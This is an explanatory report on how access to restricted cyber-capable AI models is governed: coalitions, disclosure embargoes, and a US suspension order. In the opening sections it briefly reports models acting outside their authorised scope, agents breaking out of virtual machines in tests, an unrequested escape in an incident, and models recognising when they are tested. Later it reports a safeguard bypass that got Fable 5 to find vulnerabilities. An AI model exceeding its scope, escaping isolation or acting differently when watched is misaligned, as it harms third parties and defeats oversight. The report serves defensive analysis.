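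The 0.07% figure should be treated with extra caution because OpenAI's training of the model included a simulation built to mimic the Hugging Face incident, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported, citing CyberScoop. A model trained on one kind of temptation should do well on similar ones, but that doesn't show how it will handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about that model: a test without observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also mentions evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise that it is being tested.

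Help Net Security reported that with safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in 100% of the honeypot tests. The failure rate of 0.07% without them implies that OpenAI ran the test at least about 1,300 times. If it ran about as many with the instructions, the true failure rate could still be roughly 0.2%.

If the 0.07% violation rate held for a company's real work, the company would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs. At the older model's rate of 5.51%, it could expect about 55 violations.

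AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. This can't be read as a rate of 16%, because a single run can contain several such actions and the runs covered more than one model.

### Keeping the model in scope

Models don't always follow instructions, so a company also needs controls that don't rely on them doing so. OpenAI recommends keeping security work in an isolated environment away from live systems, defining the permitted systems and actions, and monitoring what the agents do, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Anthropic requires organisations in its two upper tiers to control outgoing network connections. If a tester's computer can connect only to a laboratory copy of the username server, a model that tries to attack another company can't reach it directly.

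Isolated environments are made of software, and these models are good at finding flaws in software. Help Net Security reported that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to break out of virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. The Hugging Face incident had already shown that such an escape can happen without anyone asking for it. A company with less expertise than OpenAI should probably assume that its own isolation is weaker, and keep passwords and customer data off any machine that a model might reach by breaking out.

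OpenAI also added monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorization, and its officials said the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These measures can catch a model that strays from what its user described, but not a user who described someone else's server as her own.

To manage the remaining risk, OpenAI advises companies to start with a narrow task, name who runs it and who reviews it, and keep people involved in decisions about serious findings. A tester working on the username server might let the model read code and crash the laboratory copy without asking, but require it to get her approval before contacting any other machine. She would need to check who owns that machine before approving. If the model sends her 200 such requests a day, she may start approving them without checking.

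## How a coalition of users is governed

Hardware keys and user limits apply to one approved company at a time. But some companies receive early access to a restricted model as a group, so their duties to each other also matter. A coalition here means a group whose members share early access and accept duties in return, such as warning one another about flaws. Ordinary customers of the same product, such as two hospitals that buy the same scanner, have no such duties to each other.

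Whoever runs a coalition has to decide who admits and removes members, what members must report, who may learn of a flaw before there is a fix, and who settles disputes. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known coalition built around a restricted model, and its rules are only partly public. Microsoft and a group of Linux distributors have shared undisclosed flaws for much longer, under public rules.

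### From eleven named partners to an access tier

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, unnamed in the announcement, also got access. The partners would scan their own code and open-source software, and share information with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and published its first results in May.

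On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that in most cases it could affect over 100 million people.

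This test suits the aim of a head start, but outsiders can't apply it because Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimates or how bad an attack must be to count as catastrophic. A company that made software for a few hundred hospitals therefore had no way to tell whether it qualified.

Anthropic didn't name the new members either. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they included Netskope and Rubrik, which sell cloud security and data management. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. ENISA mainly advises others on security, so if the report is right, Anthropic probably didn't select organisations only for the importance of their own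 code.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the verification programme had given vetted teams fewer safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, while Glasswing had given its members access to Mythos, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the highest of the new tiers.

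The merger gave outsiders published criteria, which Glasswing had never offered, for getting the same models. But Anthropic's note about the merger doesn't mention any duty to share information. If that duty has lapsed, the former coalition is now more like a list of customers with similar permissions.

### What members may share and must report

At first, members had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). On 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

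Anthropic had begun to loosen the terms a week earlier. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that partners may now disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with anyone, including regulators, maintainers and the press, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms. Anthropic's spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. Partners had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts.

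The partners were nervous about sharing sensitive findings and feared attackers would target them. Those are good reasons to keep a list of unpatched flaws secret, but weaker ones to stop a member from warning someone who runs the same software.

The new terms allow members to share findings but do not require it. A member that finds a flaw in a library that a competitor also uses may warn the competitor. It may instead fix its own copy, tell the library's maintainer and leave the competitor to wait for the public patch.

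Members' duty to report to Anthropic also seems loose. Only 33 organisations supplied data for the flaw totals that Anthropic published in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). That is about a sixth of the roughly 200 members. CNA describes the source of the data as a survey, which Anthropic presumably wouldn't have needed if every member had to report its findings.

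Anthropic has also been slow to publish its own records. It put a ledger of disclosed vulnerabilities online on 22 May, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the first update came more than three months later. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by November Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, could count only 217 fixed flaws.

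Neither of Anthropic's two Glasswing announcements explains how a member could lose its place, or who decides when two members disagree about publishing a flaw. The contracts may cover both, but outsiders can't check. Since the merger, at least one ground for removal has been public. The verification programme can expel a company that serves customers without approval.

### Why one more recipient matters

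Suppose the missing length check is in an open-source library that thousands of programs use, including the username server. A Glasswing member finds it and considers telling the other members that use the library. Those members can then use a filter to keep long names from reaching their servers, without waiting for a fix. But every organisation that knows about the flaw can also leak it, whether through a dishonest employee or an email to the wrong address.

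An embargo is an agreed period during which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking during the embargo, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 recipients and 87% for 200.

The 1% figure is invented, and it should depend on how long people have to keep the secret. The table uses it as the risk over two weeks and assumes the risk stays constant.

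| Recipients | One-week embargo | Two weeks | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 48% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 96% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | over 99% |

A coalition can therefore reduce the risk by telling fewer members or publishing sooner. Glasswing has about 200 members, but they don't all learn of every flaw, and a member that finds one in its own product may not need to tell the others. Real leaks aren't fully independent. If several members use the same contractor, one break-in could expose them all, and the chance of at least one leak would be lower than the table shows.

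If news of a flaw leaks, most of the damage falls on outsiders, because they learn about it at the same time as attackers, while members already have their filters. A coalition that considered only its own members' safety would therefore tell too many of them about flaws and have little reason to publish them quickly.

### The PHP embargo

In October 2026 an embargo outside Glasswing, on two flaws in PHP, failed in several ways within a day. PHP is a programming language that runs most websites, and the flaws could let an outsider run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how more and more people came to know about them. Calif, a security company working with OpenAI's Patch the Planet, reported the first flaw on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on 18 September. The distributors who had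 to package the fix also knew. Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's programme for coordinating such disclosures, argues that every additional finder raises the odds of a leak.

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the account of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, without technical details. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Calif then mistakenly posted a video of a working attack and deleted it, but copies spread. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in advance, published software packages containing the fix, more than six hours before the planned release.

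The early release gave attackers clues to the flaws it repaired, as any published fix does. The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally and said it had found no working public exploit. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that his company respects embargoes unless there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

Both sides may have been right about the facts. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reported that Amazon's cloud division had seen exploitation attempts four days before the patch was due, but attackers can try an exploit that doesn't work or that they haven't published. The two sides argued in public about what evidence ends an embargo. Agreeing beforehand on who judges such evidence would have helped.

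Attempted attacks rose into the millions within hours of the patch. TechRadar reports that very few succeeded, probably because of a common defence that randomises where a program's code sits in memory.

Lorenc also said that one of the researchers had mentioned an upcoming PHP bug, and that Chainguard's engineers used a frontier model to track down the same flaws that night. If a hint is enough, an embargo can fail even when every recipient keeps the details secret. The table leaves out this risk, which also grows with the length of the embargo.

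### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft announced its Active Protections Program in 2008. The company's *Security through collaboration* explained that people were developing exploits much faster than before. Through the program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases its monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't installed the patches yet.

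Under Microsoft's current rules, members sign a non-disclosure agreement and must build protections themselves. Ten days after each release, they send feedback on the information they received, and after 30 days they report which flaws they built protections against. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements. Companies that sell attack tools, including tools for penetration testing, can't join. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* calls the entry criteria objective and measurable, but leaves the decision to Microsoft's "sole discretion".

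These duties haven't prevented leaks. Wee announced in *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* that Microsoft had removed one member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. In the summer of 2025, attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used its warnings to write the exploits, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

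Microsoft had notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Childs said that the first notice goes out two weeks before the patches and that the attacks began on 7 July. The patches were due the next day. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that a member leaked. Someone had discovered the flaw in May, and an attacker could have found it independently. Microsoft declined to name a suspect.

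On 20 August 2025, Microsoft announced that it would limit Chinese companies' access to vulnerability information (FDD, *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information*, 2025). Companies in countries that legally require them to report flaws to the government would get a written description instead of proof-of-concept code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). These companies now learn of flaws only six hours before the patches come out. Members without that duty can get 24 hours' notice, or five days once they have a good record. A few trusted companies are invited to help test the guidance.

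Microsoft didn't need to identify a culprit to make this change, because the rule depends on what the law might force a member to reveal, so it also penalises companies that never leaked anything. The shorter notice should make leaks less likely in general. On the table's assumptions, cutting an embargo among 50 recipients from two weeks to one day lowers the chance of a leak from 39% to about 4%. But a security company that needs two days to write and test a protection gets no benefit from six hours' notice.

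### The Linux distributors' list

A Linux distribution is a version of the operating system that a company or a group of volunteers packages and maintains. Twenty of them, including Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu, belong to a private mailing list called linux-distros, where researchers report flaws that affect several distributions. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules.

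An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, and preferably less than seven. Whoever reports a flaw must propose a publication date at the start and eventually publish enough detail for non-members to fix it too. An earlier policy allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could move to the start of the following week (Openwall, 2012).

Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The list's 14-day period is much shorter, but distributors mostly need it to package and test a fix that somebody else has written. The list asks researchers to consider telling the software's developers first, and for flaws in the Linux kernel they must do so and wait for the fix.

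Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to repair the flaw. They may not ship the fix to customers early, even without explaining what it does. A distributor in Chainguard's position would have had to wait under this rule, unless others had already published nearly everything. A member that leaks must tell the list immediately, investigate how the leak happened and explain how it will prevent another.

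To join, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. The list requires this speed because users of a slow distribution gain little if it learns of flaws a week earlier. Someone already on the list, or an established outsider, must vouch for the applicant, and the application is discussed in public.

Glasswing's test in June was how much harm an attack could do. A water utility could pass that test but fail one based on patching speed, because it may be very important and very slow to patch. Importance is still a reasonable test for a coalition whose members have months to work, but it would be a poor one for a two-week embargo.

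The distributors also argue about their rules in public. When their policy conflicted with how the kernel developers worked, a contributor to the oss-sec mailing list listed the options, from doing nothing to making an exception for the kernel. The current policy contains such an exception.

| | Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Microsoft's programme | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members | Anthropic, by invitation | Microsoft, using published criteria and its own discretion | The list, after public discussion and vouching |
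| What members owe | Sharing "to the extent they're able"; any further duties are in unpublished contracts | Protections for customers, and reports after 10 and 30 days | A share of the work, such as testing patches or chasing deadlines |
| Who may hear of a flaw early | From May, anyone a member chooses, within disclosure norms | Members under a non-disclosure agreement, mostly between six hours and five days ahead | Staff who need to know, for at most 14 days |
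| How disputes end | No published procedure | Microsoft decides | Members press for the published rules, and debate changes in public |

### Members and the companies left out

Members of a coalition often compete with companies outside it. In March 2026, shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% after Fortune revealed that Mythos existed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners about two weeks later, and a third, Netskope, reportedly joined in June. Anthropic's announcements don't mention the other four, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta and Tenable, though some may be among the unnamed members.

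A coalition member can use the model to repair its own products, while rivals without access can't, and advertise the result. It may also find a flaw in a rival's product. Disclosure norms call for telling the rival privately, but a member that delays leaves the rival's customers exposed and may benefit commercially from the delay.

The Linux distributors face the same conflict, since Red Hat, SUSE and Oracle sell competing systems. Their rules limit the conflict by allowing members to use what they learn only for repairs and by ending every advantage within 14 days, whereas Glasswing's advantage had no end date.

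Anthropic has its own commercial interests. Three launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked whether AI companies should be the ones to set the terms of such partnerships and choose whom to invite.

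In response to the excluded companies, Anthropic now lets members share their findings with organizations that don't have access to the model. Quartz reported that American banks with access had already started passing findings to community and regional banks without it. Critics cited in The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* were not satisfied, because members still see the flaws first. Shared findings also can't help a regional bank with software that only it uses, but since October such a bank has been able to apply for access to the model.

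In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for this work. Such a body could hear an excluded rival's complaint more credibly than the company that had excluded the rival. Six months later, Anthropic put Glasswing into its own verification programme, in which Anthropic and the US government together vet applicants for the top tier.

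### Maintainers who receive the reports

Open-source maintainers have to deal with a coalition's findings whether or not they are members. PHP relies on one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team had known about the problem behind the October flaws for two years, but hadn't considered it urgent and had debated how to fix it.

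Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, a small team that receives ten reports at once and fixes one flaw at a time will need 140 days, well past the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Whoever reported the flaws then has to either publish some of them before they are fixed or extend the embargo, which gives the details more time to leak.

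Besides making donations, Anthropic worked with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. It also invited maintainers to apply for access to the model through its Claude for Open Source programme. Neither measure gives maintainers a say in how many other people learn about a flaw before the fix is ready.

The linux-distros rules give maintainers a say by asking researchers to check that the software's developers accept the embargo before reporting a flaw to the list. Glasswing's published terms have no such step and rely on members to follow disclosure norms. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say yet, and to promise only deadlines they can keep. It also warns that the private reporting tool on GitHub, which hosts many projects'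 code, has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on one. A maintainer who hears from a coalition member should ask in the first reply who else already knows about the flaw.

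## What governments decide about access

A government can use a restricted model to protect its own systems, test the model and its safeguards, review the organisations that apply for access, or order the developer to stop providing it. The US government did all four in 2026, and its agencies did not always agree. In June, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to Anthropic, the department's own testers had agreed by the end of the month that the safeguards on the public model were extraordinarily strong.

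### Using and testing the models

Some US government agencies were among the first 50 or so organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing to 150 Organizations in 15 Countries* (2026). The same month, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber to vetted bodies at every level of government, from federal to local, according to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. OpenAI had recently held a workshop in Washington where staff from the Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security tried its latest model.

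Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". She expected to take some guidance from the White House. A city's security team still needed approval from both OpenAI and its employer.

Governments also test models before the public gets them. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government and Britain's AISI took part in attempts to defeat its safeguards. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set out a voluntary process for such tests, in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury and two security agencies had to create a classified benchmark to determine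 which models the process covers. The order expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence for developing or distributing a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for two models.

### Reviewing applicants

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It sets no target time for these reviews, though it aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks. In its description of the tier, Anthropic doesn't name the agency involved or explain who decides if it and the government disagree.

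The government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't easily find out. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A business registration number wouldn't reveal such a link. But if the information is secret, a refused applicant may have no chance to correct mistakes in it.

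Foreign applicants also risk exposing sensitive information to another country's government. For example, that government could learn how France tests its grid if Anthropic shared enough of a French power company's application.

In late June, the government went beyond joint reviews and itself approved a list of organisations while lifting the order that had cut off everyone's access.

### The directive of 12 June

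Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June.

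Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The rule therefore covered a German on a temporary visa in Boston, even one who worked for Anthropic. Read literally, it also covered an American in Berlin, though Anthropic mentioned only foreign nationals when describing the order.

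Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It also said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence.

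The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. On 12 June it described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

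Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Those flaws were easy, so the tests don't show whether the bypass would also work for a request that only Fable 5 could fulfil.

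### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. The Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for that concern, but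 it found no precedent for using section 744.22(b) to restrict every foreign person in every country.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, she receives an answer, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on servers, where she can't copy them. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

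The government could argue that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that a skilled person can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that particular answers count as controlled technology because they help someone build a cyberweapon. That argument would support a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all use, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

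Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Those who analysed the letter's text were more doubtful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

### How the suspension ended

The controls lasted 18 days, and most users were without Fable 5 for about 19.

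| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public, with safeguards | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions could get it back |
| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Approved US institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the companies and agencies named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An approved power company could therefore lose access even if it followed every rule.

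Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

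Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. Programmers therefore bore part of the burden of the settlement, even though Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

Nobody published the test that Anthropic had to pass. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the matter was settled in private letters, which did not explain what had triggered the action or what had satisfied the government. It warns that companies will be less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall. In this case, Amazon reported a weakness in a partner's product, as defenders want companies to do, and the report led to a shutdown.

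### Should governments have this power?

Only days before Lutnick used a similar power, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Outside assessment is useful because a developer that would lose revenue by withdrawing a model is badly placed to judge its danger alone. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

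Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models and that CAISI is responsible for them. One argument for government control over access is that officials can combine such tests with intelligence about who wants to misuse a model. The hearing also provided some accountability, because elected representatives could question Kessler in public. A company that refuses an applicant doesn't have to face such questioning.

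The hearing also showed the limits of that accountability. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments didn't have to approve this type of order, although they review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Four other members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask whether the department had tested rival models by the same standard and what would make it lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

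Their question about rival models matters because Anthropic had poor relations with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Some evidence against this is that OpenAI, a competitor, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. But OpenAI received that request before releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order three days after release.

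OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also criticized the arrangement, saying it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The process is less voluntary than the executive order suggests. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit models if they didn't follow it.

Critics, including CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, also argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt the people protecting against them. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it an "own goal". In the earlier example with 1,000 systems, if a 19-day suspension delayed the fixes by 19 days, defenders would close about 21% of the openings before attackers caught up, instead of 25%. The loss is modest, but it grows with every further week.

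The case for letting a government stop a dangerous model is fairly strong, and most of these objections concern how the American government did it. Published criteria, a deadline for review and a chance to appeal would address many of them, but not the complaint of people in other countries, who can't vote for the government that holds this power.

### Defenders outside the United States

Allied institutions got access to these models mainly through the developers. AISI got early access as a tester, while NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got theirs through Glasswing. Anthropic evidently expects applicants from abroad, because its verification programme now also accepts national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue.

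Such approval didn't protect anyone on 12 June. Lutnick's wording made no exception for allies, so even AISI would have needed a licence to keep using the two models. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, argued the same for countries whose businesses relied on the model. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* questions whether Washington meant to cut Europe off, since Americans lost access too. It suggests the order covered all foreigners because export control was the only legal tool available right away. That may be right about the motive, but such an order still cuts off European users, including hospitals.

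The hospital can prepare for this. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every tool that sends requests to an affected model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically, and to check what happens when the model is unavailable. The hospital should also ask its security suppliers which models their products use, because a French product may depend on an American model. Keeping reports, tests and patches on its own systems would let its staff finish repairs already under way.

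A second American supplier would have helped in June, because GPT-5.5 stayed available, but it would help less if the US government restricted several companies at once. No government can switch off an open-weight model that the hospital has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Such a model can search code for flaws and help write patches, even if it is weaker at writing exploits. The hospital should test its backup on a few known flaws before an emergency, because the backup may miss bugs that the restricted model would have found.

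## Showing that a reported flaw is real

An approved defender who runs a restricted model on a large program may receive more candidate findings than anyone has time to read. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents produced 2,308 candidate findings for the Linux kernel in 12 hours. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI said discovery was no longer the hard part. Its researchers had to work out which findings they could reproduce, what each would let an attacker do, and which the maintainers needed to see first.

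### From candidate to confirmed flaw

When a model reports the missing length check in the username server, the maintainer needs answers to several questions before acting on the report. The table shows the steps from suspecting the bug to proving it.

| Step | Evidence for the username bug | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model points to a line that copies the username without checking its length | Another routine may shorten long names first |
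| Reproduced | Sending 200 As to the copying routine crashes it | The tester may have bypassed the routine that shortens names |
| Reachable by an attacker | A stranger's message crashes a normally installed server over the network | A crash may be all the attacker can achieve |
| Exploitable | A message makes the server run a command the tester chose | The attack may need a setting that hardly anyone uses |
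| Correctly rated | A record of who can send the message, what they gain and which settings they need | Someone may have reported the flaw already |
| Not a duplicate | No earlier report or fix covers the same cause | Another finder may be reporting it privately at the same time |

Showing that an attacker can reach a flaw can take much more work than spotting the suspicious line. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. During a login, the kernel can free the memory that holds the user's record. This appears to be safe only if the kernel then either stores a new record or never uses the old one again. To show that an attacker can exploit the mistake, someone has to get the connection into the state where the kernel frees the record, find a path through the login code that doesn't replace it, and make the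 kernel use the freed record. The line would have been harmless if either condition had held, but Heelan found that neither did.

A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it isn't. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded many times at an exploit-writing task that Claude Opus 4.6 had almost always failed. A team that had closed its reports when Opus failed would have dismissed flaws that a better model could exploit.

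Severity is a separate judgement. The flaws OpenAI exploited in Linux let someone with a limited account take full control of the computer. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that they don't by themselves let anyone break in over the internet. An attacker would first need an account, or another flaw that gave them one.

What an attacker gains from a flaw also affects how likely it is to be exploited. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports a Microsoft count that linked only about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 disclosed vulnerabilities to real attacks. Flaws that let an outsider run code on a server made up 20% of the disclosed vulnerabilities but 37% of the exploited ones. For flaws that only knock a system offline, the shares were 16% and 7%. A flaw that let an outsider run code was therefore about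 four times as likely to be exploited as one that only knocked a system offline. Microsoft can only count attacks that somebody noticed, but the gap is large enough to justify a much higher rating for the username bug if it lets a stranger run code.

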